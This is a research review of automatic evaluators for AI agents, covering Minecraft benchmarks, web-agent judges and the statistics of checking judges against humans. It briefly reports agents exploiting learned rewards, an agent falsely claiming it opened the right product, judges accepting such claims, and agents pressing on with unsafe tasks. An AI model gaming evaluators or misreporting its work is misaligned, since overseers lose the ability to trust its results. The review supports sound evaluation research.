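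This may do little harm at first, when the agent differs from people mostly by failing. But as the agent improves, more of the remaining differences will be in style. The labels also always favour the demonstration, even once the agent has caught up, so the model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the scores. Increasing the gap from 0.8 to 5, for example, reduces the loss from 0.37 to 0.007. This may be one reason Novoseller and colleagues had to penalise large rewards to keep training stable.

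A developer can reduce the problem by taking the bad examples from the demonstrations too. Du and colleagues did this with Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday tasks, labelled with the moment when an action changes an object's state. They used clips that reached this moment as successes and earlier parts of the same videos as failures. Both kinds of clip show the same person through the same camera, so the model can't easily use the person or the camera to tell them apart.

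The resulting classifier reached 99% accuracy on its training clips but only 62% on new videos, where guessing would give 50%. The same approach would be easy to try on MakeWaterfall, since every successful demonstration begins without the player's waterfall. But it would teach a model to tell a finished waterfall from an unfinished one, not to judge which of two finished waterfalls is more beautiful.

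### The Navigation Turing Test

Developers sometimes want to measure how closely an agent resembles people. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) studied how human an agent's movement looks in a 3D video game. They trained classifiers to replace the human judges who would otherwise be needed after every change to an agent.

Seven people made 140 trips to various goals on a large game map, and two agents made similar trips, all of which were recorded. The "symbolic" agent received its own position and the direction and distance of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away its surroundings were. Both agents reached their goals reliably, so nobody could identify them by their failures alone.

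Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers to tell the human recordings from the agents'. Two received the player's coordinates, two the game video, one a picture of the route from above, and one a compressed video with each frame reduced to a single line. The researchers did not train any of them on human judgements, which they kept for the final test.

For that test, 60 people each watched ten pairs of videos and chose the video in each pair that seemed more likely to show a human player. Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and the other four showed the two agents. Half of the judges saw the person paired with the hybrid agent and picked the person 84% of the time on average. The others saw the person paired with the symbolic agent and picked the person 77% of the time. Most judges correctly picked the person in each of these pairs.

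The best classifiers agreed with that majority 85% of the time, and the worst only 58%. Surprisingly, the two best used only coordinates as input. Devlin and colleagues think the video classifiers had too few recordings to learn from, given how much detail video contains. Classifiers trained on BASALT's small set of judged videos could have the same problem.

When the judges compared the two agents, they tended to find the hybrid one more human-like. All six classifiers did poorly on these pairs, and some of their rankings were the reverse of the judges'. Each half of the study had only four such pairs, but the result is unsurprising because both agents were labelled "not human", so training gave the classifiers no information about which was closer to human. Developers need this comparison when choosing between two versions of an agent. An evaluator trained to separate BASALT demonstrations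 from agents would have the same limitation.

Even the judges were less consistent about the agents. They preferred the hybrid agent to the symbolic agent 78% of the time in the half of the study where they had also seen the hybrid agent next to real players, and 62% of the time in the other half. The researchers suggest that the other videos a judge has seen may influence the verdict, so an evaluator could be learning from judgements that would change if the judges had seen different videos.

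*Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, stresses that skill alone does not make behaviour human-like. Devlin and colleagues advise against using such classifiers directly as rewards, because agents can learn to exploit them.

### Matching video with text

*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced MineCLIP, a model that estimates how well a short Minecraft clip matches a piece of text. It can score a new task without demonstrations or verdicts for that task. The researchers trained it on 640,000 16-second clips from narrated YouTube videos, pairing each clip with the words spoken in it.

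MineCLIP has one encoder for clips and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists serves as the score. Training uses a contrastive objective. The model receives a batch of clips with their texts and must match each clip to its own text. In the standard form of this objective, the loss for clip i is

−ln [ exp(sim(i, i) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(i, j) / τ) ]

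Here sim(i, j) is the similarity between clip i and text j, the sum covers all the texts in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. For example, in a batch of three texts with τ = 0.1, if the right text has a similarity of 0.3 and the other two have 0.1, the model gives the right text a probability of 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. Training lowers the loss by making matching pairs more similar and mismatched pairs less similar.

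To score an attempt at "build a house", MineCLIP encodes the phrase once and repeatedly compares it with the agent's latest 16 frames. At Minecraft's 20 frames a second, 16 frames cover less than a second, which is too short to show an agent building a house. MineCLIP can only measure how much the current view resembles the scenes that players show while talking about building a house. An agent might therefore score well by looking at an existing house, and BASALT agents start BuildVillageHouse in a village full of houses.

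Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP with human judges on simpler tasks: finding a nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game), finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. The judges selected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. The researchers then set a threshold and counted an attempt as a success if its MineCLIP score was above it.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of attempts marked as successes that really were successes) and recall (the share of real successes that the evaluator found). MineCLIP scored between 97 and 100 out of 100 on every task. An evaluator that called everything a success would have scored 67. The original CLIP, a similar model trained on ordinary images, scored 98 on oceans but only 49 on nether portals, presumably because Minecraft's oceans look more like real things than its nether portals do.

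These results are impressive, but each task ends with something easy to see. A simpler version of MineCLIP, which averages the frames and ignores their order, did at least as well as the version that takes order into account, so recognising the scene was apparently enough. Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP both to train agents on these four tasks and to measure their success, so the agents' reported success rates are not independent evidence.

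### Vision-language models with written criteria

A vision-language model can answer questions about a video, so a developer can ask it how well an agent did. Researchers already use such models to judge agents that operate websites and computers. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 3,452 short Minecraft tasks with an automatic evaluator called AutoEval. The version they presented at a machine learning conference in 2025 uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

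In AutoEval, GPT-4o writes criteria for the task before seeing any video. The criteria cover task progress, action control, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity. GPT-4o then receives the criteria and one in every 30 frames of the video. For each of the six areas, it must cite evidence from the frames, explain its judgement and choose a grade from "very poor" (0) to "excellent" (1). Zheng and colleagues report that the model did worse when they asked for a score without criteria.

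To test AutoEval, the researchers collected 500 attempts at 60 tasks, some by agents and some by people. Twenty expert players compared pairs of attempts and chose between "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The researchers kept the 236 pairs with a clear winner and checked whether AutoEval gave the winner a higher score. The table gives F1 scores for the overall choice, including those for MineCLIP and for AutoEval with two other models in place of GPT-4o.

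| Evaluator | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| AutoEval with MiniCPM | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| AutoEval with JarvisVLA | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| AutoEval with GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

MineCLIP did far worse here than in Fan and colleagues' test, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in following events. The two lowest scores are stranger, since guessing would give about 50. An F1 score of 0 can arise when an evaluator always picks the same side. The categories are also small, averaging 47 pairs each, so the score for any one category may be unreliable.

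AutoEval with GPT-4o was much better, though two other models beat it at crafting. Crafting in Minecraft involves small pictures of items in a menu, and the authors say such detail remains difficult. Sampling one frame in 30 probably makes this harder, because at 20 frames a second the model receives only one image every 1.5 seconds and can miss a brief action.

The paper's headline claim is that AutoEval agrees with people 91.5% of the time, but that figure is the average F1 score over the six headings. On task progress, the heading closest to ordinary success, the score was 84. Both figures exclude every pair that the players called a tie or considered equally bad, and a BASALT evaluator would face many such pairs.

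The players also rated single attempts, which better shows how AutoEval handles less obvious cases. AutoEval's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 is a perfect match. Two people rating the same attempt reached 0.83 and 0.69, so AutoEval came fairly close to human consistency, but people also agreed less about creativity than about task progress. AutoEval had scored a perfect 100 on creativity in the pairwise test, probably because only the clear cases remained.

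One result from the benchmark suggests caution about low scores. Zheng and colleagues used AutoEval to grade four agents on a set of tasks that included building a waterfall. Two of the agents were versions of VPT, which cannot take instructions and so had no information about the task. They received 0.20 and 0.25 for progress on the waterfall, while STEVE-1, which did receive written instructions, got 0.05. Zheng and colleagues interpret such scores in general as partial progress. But an agent with no information about the task can only make progress by accident, so small differences between low scores may be weak evidence of differences in ability.

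On a sample of 30 attempts, AutoEval cost about an eighth as much as human judging and took about a fifth of the time. But GPT-4o has to set the criteria for good work before it grades anything. If its criteria for a waterfall leave out the view, even a grader that applies them accurately will ignore the view. A developer could write the criteria by hand or at least check them, which would take little time for BASALT's four tasks.

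### Fine-tuned success detectors

Du and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Flamingo, a 2022 vision-language model from DeepMind, by training it further on examples of the job it was to do. The model received eight frames from a clip about seven seconds long and had to answer a yes-or-no question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The correct answers came from people who had watched each attempt and marked the moment of success.

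Du and colleagues ran their largest experiment in a simulated house full of toys and furniture, where agents followed written instructions. The training data contained 546,887 attempts. They compared Flamingo with an evaluator designed for this environment. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successful attempts and on failed ones. Guessing gives 50%. People reached about 88% because they sometimes disagreed with one another.

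| Test videos | Purpose-built evaluator | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New attempts from the same source as the training data | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents on familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents on new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

The middle row is closest to BASALT, where the four tasks stay the same while the agents change. Both evaluators came within about three points of human accuracy in that row, but they were trained on hundreds of times as many videos as the BASALT judges compared. On new tasks, the purpose-built evaluator did no better than guessing, and Flamingo's advantage probably came from its earlier training on images and text from the web. That training was not enough by itself, since Flamingo was close to guessing before fine-tuning. Newer models may need less fine-tuning or none, as AutoEval's results with GPT-4o suggest.

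Longer videos raise another problem because the model judges only one clip at a time. In the simulated house, Du and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the model answered yes to any of its clips. This rule would be risky for BASALT, where a five-minute attempt contains about 43 seven-second clips. If the model wrongly said yes to 2% of clips without a waterfall, and the errors were independent, 58% of failed attempts would pass. Errors in neighbouring clips are probably related, which would lower the figure, but a small error rate per clip could still make the overall verdict unreliable.

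Du and colleagues used a different rule for a robot arm that inserted and removed gears, requiring the first clip to show a failure and the last a success. This rule would suit MakeWaterfall better, though it would still accept a natural waterfall if the agent couldn't see it at the start.

The robot experiment also shows that an evaluator can score well on familiar footage and much worse when the view changes. On videos from the usual camera, purpose-built classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate, compared with 82% to 96% for Flamingo. When the researchers switched to a camera on the other side, the purpose-built classifiers lost 12 to 48 percentage points, with some falling almost to the level of guessing, while Flamingo lost 5 to 8. Terrain, weather and light vary in a similar way in Minecraft, so a developer would need to test evaluators in worlds that look different from the training videos.

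### Checking milestones with a program

Not all recent Minecraft benchmarks have adopted learned evaluators. In *MINEEXPLORER*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) took their basic tasks from MCU but replaced its video-based scoring with programs that check milestones. These programs can check whether the agent has a certain item, is near a target and facing it, or has entered a certain area, and how many objects that area contains. They argue that such checks make a particular model's biases less likely to affect the scores.

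Language models still helped to write the checks. Several copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 divided the work of choosing tasks, designing the scene, writing the milestones and looking for mistakes. They could enter the game to see whether a scene or rule worked as planned. People then reviewed the results and rejected 226 of 1,039 tasks, or about 22%. The rejection rate rose from 11% for tasks with one step to 34% for tasks with four. When a single copy of the model did all the work, people rejected more than half of its tasks.

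Rejections had various causes, including badly designed scenes, but these rates suggest that writing reliable checks is difficult even for tasks chosen to suit such checks. The reviewers also watched only Claude Opus 4.6 attempt the tasks. A rule that worked for its attempts could fail when another agent finds a different solution.

Ju and colleagues compared the milestones with five-point human ratings of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts. The average rating was close to 4 when the program recorded every milestone as complete and below 3 when it recorded none. The program's results broadly matched the human ratings, but averages do not show how often the two differed on a single attempt.

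These checks work because the benchmark's designers decide in advance where things are. The program needs an area's coordinates to count the objects in it. In BASALT's CreateVillageAnimalPen, the agent chooses where to build the pen, so a program would have to find the pen and work out which fences belong to it before it could count the animals inside.

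## Checking an evaluator against human judges

To show that a learned evaluator can replace human judges, researchers usually have both judge the same trajectories and count how often their verdicts match. Recent papers often report agreement rates of 85% to 95%. But an evaluator can agree with people on most trajectories and still rank the agents incorrectly.

### A ranking that comes out backwards

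Suppose agent A succeeds in 50% of its attempts at a task and agent B in 40%. An evaluator accepts 90% of both agents' successes. It also accepts 5% of A's failures and 30% of B's, because B's failures are more convincing. The table shows the result over 200 attempts by each agent, assuming human judges are always right.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 90 | 72 | 162 |
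| Successes rejected | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Failures accepted | 5 | 36 | 41 |
| Failures rejected | 95 | 84 | 179 |
| Success rate according to people | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Success rate according to the evaluator | 47.5% | 54% | 50.75% |

The evaluator agrees with people in 341 of 400 cases, or about 85%, yet it ranks the worse agent first. Running more attempts would not correct the ranking, because the evaluator would make the same errors at the same rate.

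The reversal depends on the evaluator treating the two agents' failures differently. If an agent truly succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and the evaluator accepts a share r of its successes and a share f of its failures, the agent's score is

score = s · r + (1 − s) · f

When r and f are the same for both agents, the difference between their scores is (r − f) times the true difference. An evaluator that accepted 90% of both agents' successes and 17.5% of their failures would put A ahead by 7.25 points instead of 10. Equal error rates like these shrink the gap but keep the order. In the example, B overtakes A once the evaluator accepts more than about 19% of B's failures.

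### What each measure hides

The agreement rate depends heavily on how often the agents succeed. If they fail 70% of the time, an evaluator that rejects every attempt will agree with people 70% of the time. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic judges of web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in a browser. AgentTrek's judge agreed with people on 64.3% of the attempts by an agent called Agent-E. Agent-E failed 72% of the time, so rejecting every attempt would have produced a higher agreement rate.

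Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, people accept 45% of all attempts and the evaluator accepts 50.75%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 22.8% of the attempts and both reject 27.1%, so chance agreement is 49.9%. This gives a kappa of about 0.71, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Many researchers would call 0.71 substantial. Neither kappa nor the agreement rate shows that most of the errors favour B.

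In the example, precision (the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded) is 80%, and recall (the share of real successes that the evaluator accepted) is 90%. Reporting both helps show whether an evaluator is too lenient or too strict, but pooling the agents hides the problem again, because precision is 95% for agent A and only 67% for agent B. Recall is 90% for both agents. It also ignores failures, so an evaluator that accepted every attempt would have a recall of 100%.

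Rank correlation compares the order of the agents, which is closer to what a benchmark needs. Spearman's version, for n agents without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, and in the example it is −1. With only a few agents, however, a high value can easily arise by luck. The measure also treats a swap between two nearly equal agents like a swap between two very different ones. And it can equal 1 when every success rate is 20 points too high.

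The noise ceiling, or how often people agree with one another, is not a strict limit on these figures, because an evaluator can agree with human judges more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two judges are each right 94% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 89% of attempts, but a perfect evaluator would agree with either of them on 94%. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, because when a convincing failure fools both judges, they agree with each other, and an evaluator that correctly marks the attempt as a failure loses points.

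### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of human-judged trajectories for testing automatic judges. It contains 1,302 attempts by web agents built on four language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks come from five existing benchmarks and range from online shopping to updating schedules in business software.

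Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. For each attempt they recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop. They settled disagreements by discussion. To estimate the noise ceiling, a second expert judged GPT-4o's attempts on one of the benchmarks, WebArena, and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

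None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o given the agent's reasoning and actions and a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed. This performance may be similar to an agreement rate of 85%, although the precision figure sounds much worse. If 27% of the attempts succeeded, roughly the average in the results for three of the five benchmarks, this judge would agree with the experts about 86% of the time.

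The benchmarks' own scoring programs had the opposite weakness. Their precision was 83.8%, but they detected only 55.9% of the successes. In one WebArena task, the program accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence naming the park. Agreement with such a program is therefore a poor measure of how well an evaluator agrees with human judges.

Both kinds of automatic scoring changed the order of the agents. The table shows success rates on WebArena.

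| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Scoring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, while the judge scored it slightly below. The judge was also GPT-4o, so bias towards its own model can't explain the difference. The percentages fit a test set of 78 tasks, which would mean that the judge counted 15 more successes than the experts did for Qwen2.5-VL, but only six more for GPT-4o.

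An example from Lù and colleagues suggests how a judge can mistake a failed task for a successful one. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. In another case, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal found the right one but never bought it, and the judge described the purchase as complete.

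Judging side effects was harder still. When a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, read the text outline of the page, it caught 71% of the attempts with side effects, but only 7% of its warnings were correct. This is a bad sign for tasks like BASALT's, where agents must also avoid harming the village, although stronger models may do better.

### Online-Mind2Web and WebJudge

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and tested six agents on it. At least two people judged each attempt, and a third settled any disagreement. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded 61.3% of the time, although several developers had reported rates near 90% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference partly to WebVoyager's easier tasks and partly to its automatic judge, which often accepted false claims in the agents' final answers.

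Their own judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the requirements in the task description.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It reads the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

The second step helps with long attempts. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots, which may be more than a judge can handle, but a judge that sees only the last one misses what happened earlier.

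WebJudge agreed with people 83.6% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. The published figures also let us calculate what share of each agent's failures it accepted as successes. If the judge disagrees with people on a share D of attempts, and the success rate based on its verdicts is higher than theirs by G, then the failures it accepts make up (D + G) / 2 of all attempts. For Operator and the GPT-4o version, D is 18.2% and G is 10.5 percentage points, which gives 14.35%. People counted 38.7% of Operator's attempts as failures, so the judge accepted about 37% of them. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

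| Agent | Success rate: people | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini | Failures accepted, GPT-4o | Failures accepted, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% | 28% | 10% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 16% | 10% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% | 21% | 5% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% | 14% | 6% |
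| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% | 14% | 9% |

Both versions accepted a larger share of failures from Operator than from any other agent. Operator's mistakes may be harder to spot. More than half of its errors involved filters or sorting, and a page of search results with one wrong filter looks much like one with the right filters.

Human judges and the o4-mini version both ranked Operator first and Claude Computer Use 3.7 second, but the gap was five points with human judges and 11 points with the o4-mini version. At the same error rates, an Operator that truly succeeded only 53% of the time, three points less often than Claude, would still have scored about 53% and ranked above Claude, which scored 47%.

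Rank correlation with the human judges is 0.94 for the GPT-4o version and 0.83 for the o4-mini version, although the o4-mini version agreed with people more often. Neither figure means much, because the human judges put the four weaker agents within eight tasks of each other out of 300, and their order could easily change if the agents were run again. Both versions mainly recognised that two agents were much better than the other four, which a fairly crude evaluator could also do.

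Xue and colleagues then ran WebJudge on AgentRewardBench. The o4-mini version reached 82.0% precision, well above the previous best of 69.8%, by being strict. Its estimates of agents' success rates were off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 8.1 for the earlier GPT-4o judge. On WebArena it scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.3% and GPT-4o at 32.1%, though the experts had put Claude 13 points ahead. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with visual tasks, it scored GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL equally, though the experts had put GPT-4o 14 points ahead. The GPT-4o version of WebJudge was less precise, at 73.7%, but its average error was only 5.9 points. A developer who wants clean training examples might choose the o4-mini version, but the more lenient GPT-4o version estimates success rates better.

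### What a small sample can establish

Many papers collect a small set of human verdicts and use them to justify thousands of automatic ones. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a vision-language model that graded its web agents during training and testing. Three people scored 100 attempts as failures, partial successes or full successes. The paper reports that the model gave the same grade as the human majority in 88.3% of cases and came within one level in 96.7%. The second measure is lenient, because on a three-level scale it counts only confusions between failure and full success as errors.

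The percentages are also slightly puzzling, since 100 attempts can't produce 88.3%. Both percentages would fit 300 comparisons, one for each person and attempt, but the paper describes a comparison with the majority label. If the sample is 100 independent attempts, sampling error alone gives the exact agreement rate a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 93%.

*StructAgent* (2026) uses a larger sample to test a judge modelled on WebJudge. The judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts (86.0%). In the other 21, it accepted seven failures and rejected 14 successes. The paper describes this strictness as desirable because it avoids inflating success rates. But a strict judge can distort a ranking if it rejects one agent's successes more often than another's.

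For longer tasks, *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses model judges to grade work such as building a game or a web page from 0 to 10. Four experts scored 50 of these tasks, and their agreement with the model judges had a kappa of 0.93. Some versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses on a scale like this and others give none, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used. Three models in the benchmark have average scores of 47.7%, 46.9% and 46.4%. Fifty tasks are far too few to show that the judges treat these models evenly enough to tell them apart.

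The source of a sample can matter more than its size. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate a desktop computer and tend to press on with a task even when it is unsafe or impossible. Their judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.75% of 48 attempts. Kappa was 0.82 for recognising the tendency and 0.91 for recognising whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. The annotators agreed with one another about as well, at 0.82 and 0.83 on a similar measure for several raters.

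By these measures the judge was close to human consistency. But all 48 attempts came from one agent, based on GPT-4.1, and the judge went on to score nine agents. According to the judge, the GPT-4.1 agent showed the tendency in 84% of the benchmark's tasks. If the sample was similar, only seven or eight attempts were free of the tendency, which is hardly enough to measure how often the judge reports it when it is absent. Such false alarms matter more for the most careful agents, because more of their attempts are free of the tendency.

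Lopsided samples can also make a judge look better than it is. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that compared pairs of programs other systems had written to evaluate agents. The model picked the same overall winner as most of the human experts in 39 of 40 cases, but agreed with them on only 75% of the 200 separate judgements of qualities such as code and planning. The experts preferred the researchers' own system, EvalAgent, in 79.5% of comparisons, so a program that always chose EvalAgent would probably have matched them at least as often on those judgements.

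*Real-Time World Crafting* (Drake and Dong, 2025) tested a judge of computer-written game spells and materials on 80 scripts. Half were good, and half were bad, most of them made by shortening good scripts or replacing parts at random. The judge gave the good scripts significantly higher scores on all four criteria. This shows the judge can detect damage, which is easier than choosing between two sound scripts that differ in creativity. The researchers also compared it with a second model, but agreement between models can't rule out mistakes that both make.

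Small samples can still expose an evaluator that is no better than guessing, and they can sometimes reveal uneven errors. In the example with agents A and B, a sample of 50 attempts from each would contain about 25 failures by A and 30 by B. The evaluator would wrongly accept about one of A's failures and nine of B's. A researcher would probably notice this difference by reporting the agents separately, but would miss it by reporting a single agreement rate.

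Measuring the errors precisely takes much more work. If a judge accepts 15% of an agent's failures, a researcher needs about 200 failures to estimate that share to within five percentage points. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would have to make about 500 attempts to produce that many, and Online-Mind2Web has only 300 tasks. The researcher would also have to repeat the work for every agent.

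### Distribution shift between agent generations

Even a large and careful check shows how well an evaluator matches human judges only on the agents tested. A benchmark must also score future agents, whose attempts may look quite different. A difference between the trajectories used to build or check an evaluator and those it must now score is called distribution shift. It is the central difficulty because the benchmark is meant to encourage new kinds of agents. For example, signs of purposeful activity predict many of BASALT's verdicts, but they will stop being useful once every agent can build competently.

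In Online-Mind2Web, how often an automatic judge agreed with people depended on which agents it was judging. Autonomous Evaluation, one of the older judges, looks only at the final screenshot. With o4-mini, it agreed with people on 84% of attempts by the four weaker agents but only 71% of those by the two stronger ones. WebJudge, also with o4-mini, agreed on 87% and 83%. Testing only the weaker agents would have made the two judges look nearly equal.

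A change in success rates can cause part of such a drop. Kappa, calculated from the published figures for WebJudge with o4-mini, is between 0.65 and 0.74 for the weaker agents and about 0.65 for both stronger ones, so agreement beyond chance changed little. But this judge marked a larger share of Operator's failures as successes than of any other agent's, so a stable kappa doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between old and new agents.

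New agents arrive quickly. *An Illusion of Progress?* appeared in April 2025, and by October the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed Online-Mind2Web results for 22 combinations of models and agent software, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight of the ten highest scores were between 36.7% and 42.3%, so a judge whose errors differed between agents by only a few percentage points could reorder most of the top ten.

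The most direct test of an evaluator's ability to handle this shift is to hold out whole agents:

1. Divide the agents by release date, or at least by ability.
2. Build the evaluator using only the older or weaker ones, including the choice of prompt, model and threshold.
3. Fix the evaluator, then have people judge attempts by the remaining agents.
4. Report the errors for each new agent separately, and compare the evaluator's ranking with the human one.

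Few studies test an evaluator on agents that weren't used to develop it. AgentRewardBench separates development tasks from test tasks, but the same four agents appear in both. Du and colleagues tested their evaluators on new agents in a simulated house, and the evaluators did well on familiar tasks.

Xue and colleagues also tested an evaluator on agents that were not in its training data. They trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to select the relevant screenshots, using attempts by SeeAct, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.5. They held out the other three agents, two of which were much stronger than any in the training data. With o4-mini making the final decision, agreement with human judges averaged 88% for the agents used in training and 86% for the held-out agents.

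That result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The trained model only chose which screenshots to keep, and it learned to do so from other models' outputs rather than human verdicts. An evaluator trained directly on BASALT's judgements would have more opportunity to learn behaviour specific to particular agents.

A prompted judge has no training set, but its developers can still fit it to old agents by choosing whatever works best on them. Shayegani and colleagues, for example, chose the input format that made their judge agree most with people. If they made that choice using the same 48 attempts, the reported agreement is probably a little higher than the judge would achieve on new attempts, even by the same agent.

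### Testing new agents on recorded situations

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, introduced another approach, the Standardised Test Suite. The team was developing agents that follow people's instructions and answer their questions. Having people interact with every new version was slow and expensive, and faster measures often didn't correlate with the results of those interactions.

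The suite replaces the live interaction but keeps the human judges. It replays the beginning of a recorded interaction to give the agent the original context. The agent then receives an instruction and takes control, and the suite records its continuation. People watch the recording and mark it as a success or a failure. Each agent's score is the share of its continuations that succeed.

Every agent faces the same situations, just as BASALT's agents play in the same test worlds. People judge each new agent's behaviour afresh, so no automatic evaluator has to score attempts unlike those in its training data. Since people still do the judging, the only work saved is interacting with the agent.

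A follow-up paper, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), used a suite of 162 scenarios, chosen at random from sessions in which people had tried to challenge an agent. Each agent produced ten continuations per scenario, or 1,620 recordings. The paper describes the suite's scores as correlating well with human judgement in live interaction. Scores on tasks with hand-coded success checks did not necessarily correlate with that judgement. Agents trained on six such tasks, with a programmed reward for success, did poorly on the suite, presumably because they could not handle the variety of human requests.

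The correlation with live evaluation could still weaken over time. The scenarios come from sessions with earlier agents, so they reflect what people found difficult for those agents. Nobody can react to what a new agent does in a scenario, so it might do well in all 162 and still fail when a person changes the request halfway through.

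## Does an automatic evaluator defeat the benchmark's purpose?

Even an evaluator that matched human judges perfectly might be a bad addition to BASALT. Rohin Shah argued in 2021 that automatic scoring would remove the difficulty he and his colleagues wanted to study. Two years later he co-wrote the BEDD paper, which proposes automatic scoring as part of the benchmark.

### Shah's argument

The argument has three steps:

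1. BASALT tests whether developers can build agents for tasks that have no reward function.
2. Anything that scores agents automatically can serve as a reward function, because a developer can run an agent, read off the score and train the agent to raise it.
3. An automatic evaluator would therefore remove the condition that BASALT tests.

Shah argued in his newsletter that if a task's reward function is hard to write, the organisers can't have automatic evaluation either, as "otherwise that could be turned into a reward function". A commenter suggested dividing up the tasks, so that a program checked the simple parts, such as finding water, and people judged the beauty of the waterfall. Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft, but said the whole point was to create tasks for which nobody could write an automatic reward function.

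Shah also described a less direct problem. Researchers who test learning from human feedback with a reward function hidden from the agent can still see that function themselves. They try many settings, such as different network sizes, and keep the ones that earn the highest true reward, so the reward influences the agent even though the agent never receives it. Shah thought this might make such methods look better than they are. BASALT makes this kind of tuning much harder because it has no true reward. An automatic evaluator would make it easy again, even if no developer trained on its score.

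Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) claimed instead, in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, that a good automatic score would be hard to obtain at all. They wrote that any metric other than human evaluation would probably require "some sort of formal specification". If so, no learned evaluator would be worth using, and nobody would have to decide whether to allow one.

By 2023 the organisers' position had shifted. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues, including Shah, propose automatic evaluation to give developers quick feedback and a first assessment of a new agent, while people still give the final scores. This proposal is consistent with the newsletter on final scoring, since both take human judgement as the ground truth. The two conflict over development, because quick feedback lets a developer change an agent, check the score and keep whatever works, which is the kind of tuning Shah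 had praised BASALT for making difficult.

Experience with the BASALT competition suggests a reason to replace human evaluators with a learned metric, since a benchmark doesn't test much if few people can make progress on it. BASALT received 271 submissions in 2021, compared with 1,190 for its sister contest, MineRL Diamond, where a fixed reward function scores the agents. Only about five BASALT teams did more than modify or extend the baseline code. Shah and colleagues suspect that the lack of a reward function was one cause, because entrants found it hard to judge whether a change had helped.

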